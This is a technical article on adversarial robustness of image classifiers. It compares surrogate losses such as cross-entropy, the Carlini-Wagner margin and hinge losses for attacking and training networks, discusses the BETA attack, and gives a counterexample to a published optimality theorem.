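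Apart from ties, the proof uses only the fact that every wrong output has a higher loss than every right output. We call this order agreement. Dividing $M$ by a positive quantity preserves order agreement, even if that quantity varies from input to input, because the sign of $M$ stays the same. Cross-entropy lacks order agreement with three or more classes, so an attacker who maximises it perfectly can still miss an error.

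### One search per wrong class

As a picture changes, the highest-scoring wrong class can switch from one class to another, and the gradient of $M$ jumps at each switch. Robey and colleagues avoid these jumps by swapping the order of two maximisations:

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \max_{l \neq y} \big(z_l(x') - z_y(x')\big) = \max_{l \neq y} \max_{x' \in A(x)} \big(z_l(x') - z_y(x')\big)$$

Their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong class $l$, using an off-the-shelf optimiser to increase $z_l - z_y$. Whenever a step takes the picture outside the attack set, BETA moves it back to the nearest allowed point. After a fixed number of steps, BETA returns the picture with the largest margin loss across all the searches.

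Robey and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and scores three classes as $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input $(0, -1)$ gets scores of 1, 0 and 0, and its correct class is the first. The attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of up to 0.8.

The search for the third class maximises $x_1 + x_2$, so it moves diagonally to about $(0.57, -0.43)$. The scores there are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the model wrongly answers with the third class. The search for the second class does equally well in the mirror-image direction. BETA can return either result, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy finds neither.

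On CIFAR-10, BETA needs nine searches per picture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it would need 999. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, limits computation by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir show that other classes are sometimes better targets. They rank classes by the gap in scores divided by the rate at which the gap can close, which for a linear model gives the distance to the boundary with that class.

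Their attack found errors on some ImageNet images where AutoAttack had failed, in one case by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest score. The proposition requires a search for each wrong class, so an attack that skips classes can miss an error even if each of its searches is perfect.

### BETA compared with AutoAttack

BETA's searches are also imperfect, because a neural network's scores have many local maxima. In 2023, Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with an attack set of 8/255. BETA took 30 steps per class, while AutoAttack ran for its default 100 iterations.

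Depending on the network, accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack fooled the network on 3 to 17 more pictures in a test set of 10,000. BETA was about five times as fast on average.

These results show that a standard optimiser with no special tuning comes close to much more elaborate attacks. They do not show that BETA's objective is better than existing ones. In the same test, APGD-T, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, was also limited to 30 steps. It equalled BETA on one network and found more errors on the other eight. APGD-T also targets one wrong class at a time, and it maximises the same difference of scores divided by a positive quantity, so its loss has order agreement too.

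Later work found that losses with the same guarantee can perform differently in practice. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, convert the scores into probabilities and maximise the probability margin:

$$\max_{l \neq y} p_l - p_y$$

The probability margin has the same sign as the Carlini-Wagner loss on every output, so a perfect search would find errors on the same inputs with either loss. Real searches can give different results because the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss involves only the right class and the leading wrong class, while the gradient of the probability margin involves all classes. In tests on 29 networks with the same search method, using the probability margin lowered measured accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points compared with the best of three older losses, including the Carlini-Wagner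 loss. The drop was largest on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.22 points.

Xie and colleagues also ran 17 attacks in sequence on ten CIFAR-10 networks. On every network, the combination found errors that AutoAttack had missed, lowering measured accuracy by 0.07 to 0.99 points. AutoAttack's accuracy figures are therefore somewhat too high, and nearly matching them is weaker evidence than nearly matching the true adversarial accuracy.

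The networks in BETA's test are also no longer the strongest. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the best of them had fallen to fifth place on RobustBench.

### Training on the errors BETA finds

Robey and colleagues also used BETA for adversarial training. Their method, BETA-AT, runs BETA on each training image and then updates the network to lower the cross-entropy on the altered image.

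It makes sense to give the attacker and the defender different losses because the attacker needs order agreement to be sure of finding errors, while the defender needs a loss that is at least some fixed positive constant on every error. For cross-entropy, that constant is ln 2. If the attacker finds $x^*$ exactly for each example, the adversarial error is at most the average cross-entropy at these worst points divided by ln 2.

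Robey and colleagues focused their experiments on robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new pictures peaks partway through training and then falls. A defender can limit this drop by saving copies of the network during training and keeping the best one. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested the best and final copies against five attacks. Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any single attack, so the table gives the lowest of the five results, in percent. PGD here is the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES and MART are variants of it.

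| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, final copy | Lowest accuracy under attack, best copy | Lowest accuracy under attack, final copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.21 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.42 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 77.20 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 86.67 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.30 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 81.72 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

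The older methods lose between 2.4 and 4.2 points by the end of training, while BETA-AT loses at most 0.4. A defender who keeps the best copy from training gains much less from BETA-AT. Comparing best copies, BETA-AT is half a point behind MART with 10 steps and half a point ahead with 20. It also takes more computation, because 10 steps for each of nine wrong classes means 90 gradient steps per picture, compared with 10 for the other methods.

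Robey and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting happens because the attacker in ordinary adversarial training maximises the wrong loss. The experiment fits this explanation, but BETA-AT also gives the attacker nine times as many steps, which could by itself affect the result.

Other methods have since closed the gap too. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two of them, ReBAT and RPAT++, on a network of similar size. With ReBAT, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.72% for the best copy to 50.70% for the final copy, and with RPAT++ it fell from 51.00% to 50.71%. These figures are more than five points above BETA-AT's.

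### The claim about the defender

Gao and colleagues make a stronger claim for the Carlini-Wagner loss. Their theorem states that, among networks with a fixed architecture and bounded parameters, a network that minimises the average worst-case margin loss also has the highest adversarial accuracy. If this were true, defenders could train on a continuous loss and know that reaching its minimum also minimised adversarial error.

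The proof compares two games. Write $m(\theta)$ for the average margin loss of model $\theta$ when the attacker plays a best response, and $e(\theta)$ for its adversarial error, with ties counted as errors. The defender minimises $m$ in the margin game and $e$ in the error game. The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. Any attack that is a best response to $\theta$ in the margin game is also a best response to $\theta$ in the error game. This is correct and follows from order agreement.
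2. For each model, best responses in the two games therefore cause the same share of errors, $e(\theta)$. This is also correct.
3. A model that minimises $m$ in the margin game therefore minimises $e$ as well.

The third step does not follow. The first two steps compare different attacks on one model, and show that an attacker can use the margin loss to find $e(\theta)$. The third step compares different models, and nothing in the proof shows that a model with a lower $m$ also has a lower $e$.

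### A counterexample with one weight

This small example, which is not from the paper, shows that the theorem is false. Let the model be $f(x) = wx + b$, with $w$ and $b$ both between −1 and 1. It answers "+1" when $f(x)$ is positive and "−1" when it is negative. Class +1 makes up 90% of the inputs, all at $x = 0.5$, and class −1 makes up the other 10%, all at $x = -0.5$. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.1.

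With two classes, the Carlini-Wagner loss is $-yf(x)$. If $w$ is positive, the attacker moves every input towards zero, to 0.4 or −0.4. The average worst-case loss is then

$$m(w, b) = 0.9\,(-0.4w - b) + 0.1\,(-0.4w + b) = -0.4w - 0.8b$$

Both terms fall as the parameters grow, so the minimum is at $w = b = 1$. (Negative values of $w$ give higher losses.) The table compares this model with one that has $b = 0$:

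| Model | Worst loss on class +1 | Worst loss on class −1 | Average loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$, $b = 1$ | −1.4 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 90% |
| $w = 1$, $b = 0$ | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 100% |

The model with the lowest loss predicts "+1" for every input, attacked or not. It gets class −1 wrong, but its extra confidence on class +1 lowers the average loss by more than those errors raise it. The other model withstands every allowed attack but has a much higher loss.

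A smaller imbalance between the classes is enough. If class +1 makes up 51% of the inputs, the average loss is $-0.4w - 0.02b$. The minimum is still at $w = b = 1$, but the adversarial accuracy there is only 51%. With exactly equal classes, the loss does not depend on $b$ when $w = 1$. The perfect model with $b = 0$ then has the same loss as the model with $b = 1$, which is wrong on half the inputs.

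Wider limits on the parameters do not help. If $w$ and $b$ can range from −10 to 10, the minimum moves to $w = b = 10$, and the answers stay the same.

With small changes, the example also fits the setting of Gao and colleagues, where inputs lie between 0 and 1 and each class has its own score. The two classes are now at 0.9 and 0.1, and each score has one weight and one bias between −1 and 1. The difference between the scores is then $wx + b$ with $w$ and $b$ between −2 and 2, and the average loss is $-0.7w - 0.8b$. The minimum at $w = b = 2$ again misclassifies class −1, even though $w = 2$ and $b = -1$ would classify every input correctly.

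Replacing the defender's loss with cross-entropy, as Robey and colleagues do, does not guarantee the most accurate model either. With the original limits of −1 and 1, minimizing cross-entropy also gives $w = b = 1$, where the average loss is about 0.30, compared with 0.51 for the perfect model. With limits of −10 and 10, it gives $w = 10$ and $b \approx 1.1$, which classifies every input correctly. Cross-entropy falls very little when the model becomes more confident on inputs it already classifies easily, so once the scores can be large enough, correcting the rare class lowers the loss more.

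The error in the theorem also invalidates Gao and colleagues' proof that adversarial training gives an adversarial accuracy at least as high as training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary loss. The two accompanying inequalities about losses have separate proofs and still hold. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained networks on the Carlini-Wagner loss to reach the maximum adversarial accuracy, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the 40.1% they measured is that maximum. The error does not affect their proof that a model with the lowest worst-case loss exists.

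The same researchers repeated the claim about optimal accuracy in a 2023 workshop paper, *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning*. There appears to be no published correction.

### Repairing the claim

The simplest repair is to have the defender minimise the error count instead of the margin loss. The attacker can still maximise the margin loss, because the first two steps of the proof show that doing so finds each model's adversarial error. A model that minimises the error count under this attack has the highest adversarial accuracy by definition, and on a finite sample such a model always exists. In the example, every model with $w = 1$ and $b$ strictly between −0.4 and 0.4 is a minimiser. The drawback is that the defender must again minimise a function with no useful gradient.

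Another repair is to clip the loss, so that a very confident right answer lowers it no more than a moderately confident one. The ρ-margin loss does this by being 1 for every wrong answer and 0 once the margin reaches ρ. If some model in the class achieves a margin of at least ρ on every attacked input, its clipped loss is 0, so any model that minimises the clipped loss also has a loss of 0 and makes no errors (apart from a set of inputs with probability zero). With ρ = 0.4 in the example, the perfect model has a loss of 0, and the model with $w = b = 1$ has a loss of 0.1.

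The clipping point has to suit the margins the models can reach. With ρ = 1, no allowed model that gets both classes right has a clipped loss below 0.28, while the model with $w = b = 1$ still has a loss of 0.1, so the defender gives up class −1 again. The probability margin of Xie and colleagues fails here for a similar reason. It always lies between −1 and 1, but it hardly levels off at such small scores, and its average is lower for $w = b = 1$ (about −0.51) than for the perfect model (about −0.20). The theory of adversarial consistency addresses the harder question of what clipping guarantees when no model is perfect.

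The defender can also keep the Carlini-Wagner loss unclipped and minimise its largest value over all inputs instead of its average. If some model in the class withstands every attack on a finite sample, its largest margin loss over the sample is negative. The model that minimises the largest loss must then also have a negative largest loss, so it classifies every attacked input correctly. In the example, the largest loss is $-0.4w + |b|$ for positive $w$, and it is smallest at $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is the perfect model.

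This repair works only if a fully robust model exists, and a single mislabelled input can rule that out. Suppose one of the inputs at 0.5 is labelled −1. No model can fit both labels at the same point, so the largest loss cannot be below zero. The only model that reaches zero has $w = b = 0$. It scores every input as a tie, so its adversarial accuracy is 0% if ties count as errors, while the model with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ gets every input right except the mislabelled one.

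## Cross-entropy, squared error and other losses: which bounds survive

With three or more classes, cross-entropy has the opposite strengths to the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. A small enough worst-case cross-entropy rules out errors, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss errors that exist.

Three properties are involved, and discussions of surrogate losses often run them together:

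- A loss has domination if it is never negative and every error costs at least some fixed amount $c > 0$. A bound on the loss then also bounds the errors.
- It has order agreement if, as with the Carlini-Wagner loss, every wrong output has a higher loss than every right output.
- It has adversarial consistency if driving the worst-case loss to its minimum also drives the adversarial error to its minimum.

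Domination and order agreement concern single outputs, so a little algebra is enough to check them. Consistency compares whole models and requires much harder theorems. Frank, for example, uses the gap between a model's surrogate loss and the lowest possible surrogate loss to bound the gap between its adversarial error and the lowest possible adversarial error.

Domination needs neither of those minimum values. If an attack succeeds on an input, the worst-case loss there is at least $c$, so averaging over inputs gives

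$$\text{adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{\rho(\theta)}{c}$$

The Carlini-Wagner loss has no such bound because it can be negative, as the one-weight example showed.

### The cheapest error and the costliest right answer

Cross-entropy is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the model's answer is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability, so $p_y$ is at most ½ and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So any loss below ln 2 means the answer is correct.

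A high enough loss proves the answer wrong. With $K$ classes, a loss of ln $K$ or more means that $p_y$ is at most $1/K$. The other $K - 1$ classes then average at least $1/K$ each, so at least one of them ties with the right class or beats it. (Ties count as errors throughout.)

When the cross-entropy loss is between ln 2 and ln $K$, the answer can be right or wrong. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the right class a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.20. If the other nine classes share the remaining 70% equally, each gets about 8% and the answer is right. If one of them gets 40%, the answer is wrong. The range of ambiguous losses runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 with the thousand classes of ImageNet. With two classes there is no such range, because both thresholds are ln 2.

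Squared error on the raw scores also has domination. An error requires some wrong class $l$ with $z_l \ge z_y$, and $(z_y - 1)^2 + z_l^2$ is then smallest when both scores are ½, so every error has a loss of at least ½. But a high squared error never proves that an answer is wrong, even with two classes. Scores of 3 for the right class and 0 for the other give a correct answer with a loss of 4, while scores of 0.4 for the right class and 0.6 for the other give a wrong answer with a loss of only 0.72. This is why the attacker who maximised squared error on the grey square brightened it instead of darkening it.

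The Brier score, used to grade forecasts, applies squared error to the probabilities, which removes the penalty for overconfident right answers. An error still gives a loss of at least ½. When the answer is right, no probability exceeds $p_y$, so the squared probabilities add up to at most $p_y$ and the loss is at most $1 - p_y$. Since $p_y$ is then above $1/K$, the loss is below $1 - 1/K$. The two bounds are both ½ with two classes, but 0.5 and 0.9 with ten.

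Some losses have both properties for any number of classes. One is a multi-class hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 + M)$, where $M$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss. This hinge loss is at least 1 for every error and below 1 for every right answer.

| Loss | Any lower loss proves the answer right | This loss or more proves it wrong | Domination | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
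| Cross-entropy, 2 classes | 0.69 | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| Cross-entropy, 10 classes | 0.69 | 2.30 | yes | no |
| Squared error on scores | 0.5 | no such value | yes | no |
| Squared error on probabilities, 10 classes | 0.5 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Multi-class hinge | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

In two-class theory, any strictly decreasing function of the margin $yf$ has order agreement, because errors are the outputs with a margin of zero or less. The hinge and ρ-margin losses are flat in places, but they also have order agreement because they are lower at every positive margin than at zero. If the loss $\varphi$ is also nonnegative, the smallest loss on an error is $\varphi(0)$. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the TRADES training method, requires $\varphi(0) \ge 1$ for its upper bound on adversarial error. The logistic loss meets this condition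 when divided by ln 2.

Linear models show order agreement at its simplest. Suppose a two-class model computes $w \cdot x$ and the attacker can change each coordinate of the input by up to $c$. The best response lowers the margin by $c\lVert w \rVert_1$, which is $c$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case logistic loss is therefore

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(y\, w \cdot x \,-\, c\lVert w \rVert_1)}\big)$$

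*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this formula to analyse training. The same altered input also maximises the exponential and Carlini-Wagner losses, so it doesn't matter which of these losses a perfect attacker uses.

### A harmless output with a higher loss

Robey and colleagues give an example of how a cross-entropy attacker goes wrong with more classes. The right class is the first of $K$, and the attack set contains one input for which the model outputs the probabilities

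$$(1/K + \epsilon,\; 1/K - \epsilon,\; 1/K,\; \dots,\; 1/K)$$

and another for which it outputs

$$(0.5 - \epsilon,\; 0.5 + \epsilon,\; 0,\; \dots,\; 0)$$

The model classifies the harmless input correctly and the harmful one incorrectly. With $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it gives the right class a probability of 11% on the harmless input and 49% on the harmful one. Cross-entropy is higher on the harmless input (2.21 versus 0.71), so the attacker submits that input and reports that the model survived.

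The mistake happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, while an error depends on whether any single competitor has more. In the harmless output the model is almost completely undecided, but no competitor is ahead. Other losses rank the two outputs as follows, with the logarithms of the probabilities as scores where a loss needs scores:

| Loss | Harmless output | Harmful output | The attacker picks |
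|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 | the harmless one |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.88 | 0.52 | the harmless one |
| Carlini-Wagner | −0.10 | 0.04 | the harmful one |
| Probability margin | −0.01 | 0.02 | the harmful one |
| Multi-class hinge | 0.90 | 1.04 | the harmful one |

Robey and colleagues call the numbers in the example logits but calculate the loss as if they were probabilities. Treating them as raw scores gives losses of 2.29 and 1.93, and the attacker still picks the harmless input. With $K$ classes, the harmless output has the higher loss only if $1/K + \epsilon$ is less than $0.5 - \epsilon$, which is impossible with two classes and requires $\epsilon$ to be below 1/12 with three.

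The example assumes its two outputs, but the same thing happens in the three-class linear model that Robey and colleagues used to illustrate BETA. The highest cross-entropy in that attack set is about 0.97, at a point where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the answer is right. The errors that BETA finds have a lower cross-entropy, about 0.92. Both values lie between ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln 3 (about 1.10), where the loss alone doesn't determine whether the answer is right.

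Such mistakes can happen only when the right class has a narrow lead. Cross-entropy equals

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{l \neq y} e^{z_l - z_y}\Big)$$

If the correct class leads every other class by more than $\ln(K - 1)$, the sum is below 1 and the loss is below $\ln 2$, which is less than the loss of any error. An attacker can therefore mistake a correct output for a better attack than an error only if the correct class leads the runner-up by at most about 2.2 with ten classes, or 6.9 with a thousand.

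Multiplying all scores by a constant $\mu > 1$ before computing the loss narrows this range by a factor of $\mu$ and leaves the model's answers unchanged. In the ten-class example, multiplying by 16 is enough to give the harmful output the higher loss. As $\mu$ grows, maximising cross-entropy approaches maximising the Carlini-Wagner loss.

Robey and colleagues use a related expression to smooth the maximum over wrong classes:

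$$\frac{1}{\mu} \ln \sum_{l \neq y} e^{\mu (z_l - z_y)}$$

It is an upper bound on the largest difference of scores, although they describe it as a lower bound, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. An attacker who maximised it with $\mu = 1$ would be maximising cross-entropy again. Their smoothed training algorithm avoids this problem by searching each wrong class separately and using the smoothing only to weight the results.

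### From a worst-case loss to an error rate

A defender can still use cross-entropy to bound adversarial error. For each input $x$, let $x^M$ be the member of the attack set with the highest Carlini-Wagner loss. If the attack set contains an error, $x^M$ is one, and its cross-entropy is at least ln 2. If not, its cross-entropy is still at least 0. The cross-entropy at $x^M$ also cannot exceed the maximum over the whole attack set. Averaging over inputs gives

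$$\text{adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{ce}}(f_\theta(x^M), y)\big]}{\ln 2} \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L_{\text{ce}}(f_\theta(x'), y)\big]}{\ln 2}$$

Suppose 90% of inputs have a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1, and both the margin attack and the cross-entropy attack reach it. The other 10% have the two outputs from the ten-class example in their attack sets. The true adversarial error is 10%, since a loss of 0.1 rules out errors on the first 90%. The margin attack finds the harmful outputs, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.71, or about 0.16, and dividing by ln 2 gives a bound of 23%. The cross-entropy attack finds the harmless outputs, so its average loss is about 0.31, which gives a bound of 45%.

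If the defender counts how many of the cross-entropy attacker's altered inputs fool the model, the estimated error rate is 0%, which is wrong. The loss from the same attack gives a correct upper bound of 45% on the error rate.

A defender who knows the worst-case cross-entropy of each input can bound the adversarial error more tightly by counting inputs than by averaging their losses. Every input with an error has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2, and every input with a worst-case loss of ln $K$ or more has an error. The adversarial error therefore lies between the share of inputs that reach ln $K$ and the share that reach ln 2. In the example those shares are 0% and 10%, so counting gives the exact upper limit.

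The averaged bound becomes useless once the average loss reaches ln 2, because it then only limits the error rate to 100%. An average loss of ln 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the right class under attack is ½. The bound can easily be this weak for a model that is often unsure under attack.

### Whether surrogate losses void "all guarantees"

Robey and colleagues open their paper by claiming that replacing the error count with a surrogate loss "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". The same work appears as a chapter in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

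They support the claim with an inequality. If $x^C$ is the attack that maximises the surrogate, the error at $x^C$ is at most the worst-case surrogate loss. They call this the only available conclusion. It is weak, since the model may answer correctly at $x^C$ while the loss is high. But the surrogates they consider are at least as large as the error count at every member of the attack set, so the worst-case loss also bounds the worst-case error. That guarantee survives the replacement, and Gao and colleagues' existence theorem can build on it. The theorem shows that a model with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy exists, and the guarantee bounds that model's adversarial error by its worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2.

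An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly can still undercount errors, so the resulting accuracy figure is not a guarantee. Training can also lower the loss without removing errors. In the example, a defender could lower the loss of the harmless outputs from 2.21 to 0.75 and leave that of the harmful ones unchanged. The average worst-case loss would fall from 0.31 to about 0.17, but the adversarial error would still be 10%.

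Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such attacks "does not guarantee any improvement in robustness". That is true of small reductions in the loss, but in the example, improvement is certain once the defender's average worst-case loss falls below about 0.07, which is 10% of ln 2. At an average of 0.03, the adversarial error would be at most 4.3%.

The remedy they propose is the game that BETA-AT tries to solve:

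$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{ce}}(f_\theta(x^M), y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad x^M \in \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)}\, \max_{l \neq y} \big(z_l(x') - z_y(x')\big)$$

The defender now minimises the middle quantity in the chain of bounds, which is never larger than the worst-case cross-entropy. The bound for any given model is therefore at least as tight, and in the example it is 23% instead of 45%. Inputs that tie for the highest margin may have different cross-entropies, but the bound holds whichever one the attacker returns.

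The multi-class hinge loss is a counterexample to Robey and colleagues' further claim that the attacker and the defender must optimise different objectives to preserve the guarantees. If both players use it, the game is zero-sum, the worst-case loss bounds the adversarial error, and an attacker who maximises the loss finds an error whenever one exists. In practice, the loss is flat at zero wherever the right class leads by more than 1, so a gradient attack that starts there has no gradient to follow. The attacker can avoid this by maximising the Carlini-Wagner loss instead, which has its maximum in the same place whenever the worst-case hinge loss is positive.

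Other researchers have used games that are not zero-sum because the attacker has its own goals. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) starts from the usual zero-sum game over errors, with cross-entropy replacing errors in practice, and proposes attackers with their own incentives as an alternative. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), the learner minimises its loss on ordinary and attacker-generated data together, while the attacker minimises a separate loss on its own data. The paper names a 2011 study by Brückner and Scheffer as a precedent.

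A bound derived for an attacker with particular goals may not hold for attackers with other goals. The formulation of Robey and colleagues avoids this limitation because its attacker uses the margin only to find errors.

Their experiments show roughly how many errors a cross-entropy attack misses in practice. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the CIFAR-10 networks from their training comparison, using the best saved copy of each. The PGD attack maximises cross-entropy.

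| Training method | Under PGD, 40 steps | Under BETA, 10 steps per class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.91 | 43.64 | 2.27 |
| TRADES | 47.76 | 44.31 | 3.45 |
| MART | 48.41 | 44.81 | 3.60 |

PGD's accuracy figures are therefore at least 2.3 to 3.6 points too high. The choice of loss may not explain the whole gap, because BETA also takes more than twice as many gradient steps per image here. On the final checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, the order was reversed, with accuracy of 39.45% under PGD and 40.21% under BETA.

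*A message to the AC*, an unsigned set of replies to reviewers that appears to come from Robey and colleagues, contains a more careful version of their argument. The writers say that maximising the error count is correct but intractable, that maximising cross-entropy is tractable but incorrect, and that maximising the margin is both correct and tractable. By "tractable" they mean that gradient methods can approximate the solution, and they concede that nobody can find the exact maximum of cross-entropy or the margin for deep networks. This version depends only on the failure of order agreement, which the counterexamples prove.

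### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, had already proposed a different loss for the attacker. They studied two classes. The defender minimises the logistic loss, and the attacker maximises its reflection about the origin, which at margin $z = yf(x)$ is

$$-\ln(1 + e^{z})$$

They reasoned that an attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error count, whereas the logistic loss (divided by ln 2) is an upper bound. The reflected loss is a lower bound, but only because it is always negative and the error count is 0 or 1. It finds errors because it decreases as the margin grows, not because it is a lower bound, and the ordinary logistic loss also decreases with the margin. With two classes, a perfect attacker would choose the same input with either loss.

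The slope that a gradient attack follows changes with the loss. At margin $z$, the logistic loss has a slope of size $1/(1 + e^{z})$ and the reflected loss has one of size $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. For a confident right answer with a margin of 5, these are about 0.007 and 0.993. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore barely moves on the logistic loss but takes nearly full-size steps on the reflected loss.

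Mianjy and Arora tested the idea on handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST collection, with a two-layer network of 100 hidden units. The figures below are the percentages of test digits on which each attack fooled an ordinarily trained network, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack | Logistic loss | Reflected loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| BIM, several steps | 28.6 | 28.6 |
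| PGD, L∞ distance up to 0.1 | 3.3 | 28.6 |
| PGD, L2 distance up to 2 | 0.3 | 25.6 |

The pattern fits the explanation by slopes. FGSM and BIM use only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and the gradients of both losses have the same signs, so reflection makes no difference to them. The two PGD attacks improved greatly. A defender who relied on the L2 attack with the logistic loss would have reported an error of 0.3% for a network that fails on at least 25.6% of digits, even though the logistic loss has order agreement here.

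With L2 attacks, training against the reflected loss also reduced the error under the reflected attack from 3.4% to 0.8%. But networks trained on the much weaker ordinary attacks were still fairly robust, and Mianjy and Arora concluded that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack.

### What the reflected loss lets them prove

The reflected loss is concave in the margin, and this allowed Mianjy and Arora to prove that the attack makes progress. Their theorem covers two-layer networks with leaky ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and multiply negative ones by a constant $\alpha$. Let $q(x')$ be the probability the network gives the wrong class at $x'$, and let $x^*$ be an input in the attack set that fools the network by a sufficient margin. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, an attack limited to L2 distance $\nu$ finds an input $\hat{x}$ with

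$$q(x^*) \;\le\; 2\, q(\hat{x}) + \frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}$$

In the long run, the wrong class is therefore at least half as probable at $\hat{x}$ as at $x^*$. This does not guarantee that $\hat{x}$ fools the network. If $q(x^*)$ is 0.8, the theorem allows $q(\hat{x})$ to be as low as 0.4, where the network's answer is still right.

It is enough for the defender, though, and the reason is domination. At every error the wrong class has a probability of at least ½, so the share of inputs with a sufficiently effective attack is at most twice the average of $q(x^*)$ over all inputs, counting it as zero where no such attack exists. By the inequality above, this share is at most

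$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(\hat{x})\big] + \frac{8\nu^2}{\eta T}$$

If training lowers $q$ at the inputs the attack finds, it also limits the errors that the attack did not find.

Mianjy and Arora prove that training does lower it when a straight boundary separates the two classes and every input is at least a distance $\gamma$ from it, with $\gamma$ larger than the attack radius $\nu$. The number of training steps needed to reach an error of about $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/((\gamma - \nu)^2 \epsilon^2)$, so halving the gap between $\gamma$ and $\nu$ roughly quadruples it. The result holds for any network width, whereas earlier proofs required very wide networks and assumed that something outside the training procedure supplied the best attack.

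The assumption about the data is strong because, as Mianjy and Arora acknowledge, a linear classifier would already solve such a problem. The theorem also leaves out attacks that barely fool a nonlinear network. Mianjy and Arora explain that an attack may need an unlimited number of steps to find an input that barely crosses the boundary. The defender can make the excluded margin as small as desired by scaling the network's fixed output weights, but it disappears only for linear networks.

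In later work from the same group, Zhang, Wang and Arora no longer assume anything about the data distribution. They study generalisation in two-layer networks with smooth activations, that is, how well a network's performance under attack carries over from the training sample to new inputs.

### Extending the reflected loss to many classes

With more than two classes, the attacker must choose which wrong class to make more probable. Mianjy and Arora tried targeting the most probable wrong class and showed that this can fail even for a linear model. Their example has three classes with scores $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $10x_2$, an attack radius of 0.3, and an input of $(1, 0)$ that belongs to the first class. The scores start at 2, 1 and 0, so the attacker targets the second class. But the second score is always half the first, so it stays below the first throughout the attack set. Moving the input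 to $(1, 0.3)$ would cause an error by raising the third score to 3 while the first stays at 2.

Trying every wrong class would fix this example, but maximising a wrong class's probability still lacks order agreement. With the correct class listed first, the highest wrong-class probability is 47% for a correctly classified output of 48%, 47% and 5%, but only 36% for a misclassified output of 30%, 36% and 34%. The attacker needs to maximise the difference between the wrong and right classes, as BETA does.

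In a small three-class test, Mianjy and Arora found that the reflected loss ranked attacks far better than cross-entropy. The model's scores were the input itself, starting at $(3, 2, 1)$ with the first class correct, and the attack set was just large enough to contain an error. They computed both losses on a grid of 800 × 800 × 800 points and counted how many of the highest-ranked attacks changed the label. Cross-entropy did worse because it can rank a correctly classified point above an error. By direct calculation, its maximum over the attack set is about 0.806, at scores of roughly $(2.49, 2.48, 1.12)$, where the first class still narrowly leads. The error at $(2.499, 2.5, 1)$ has a cross-entropy of only 0.800.

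The advantage disappeared in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where they trained a deep network with and without the reflected loss in 16 combinations of attack size and number of steps. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was higher with the reflected loss in 5 combinations and lower in 11, and the difference was never much above 0.6 points. These results suggest that replacing cross-entropy in the attack need not improve training much. They do not test order agreement, because the version of the loss they used lacks it.

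In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024), an attacker alters training data so that a network learns badly from it. The paper replaces the attacker's cross-entropy, which can rise indefinitely, with an equivalent loss that has an upper limit. In the experiments, the loss on the altered data converged after this change, whereas with cross-entropy it had failed to converge even when the researchers limited the size of the gradients.

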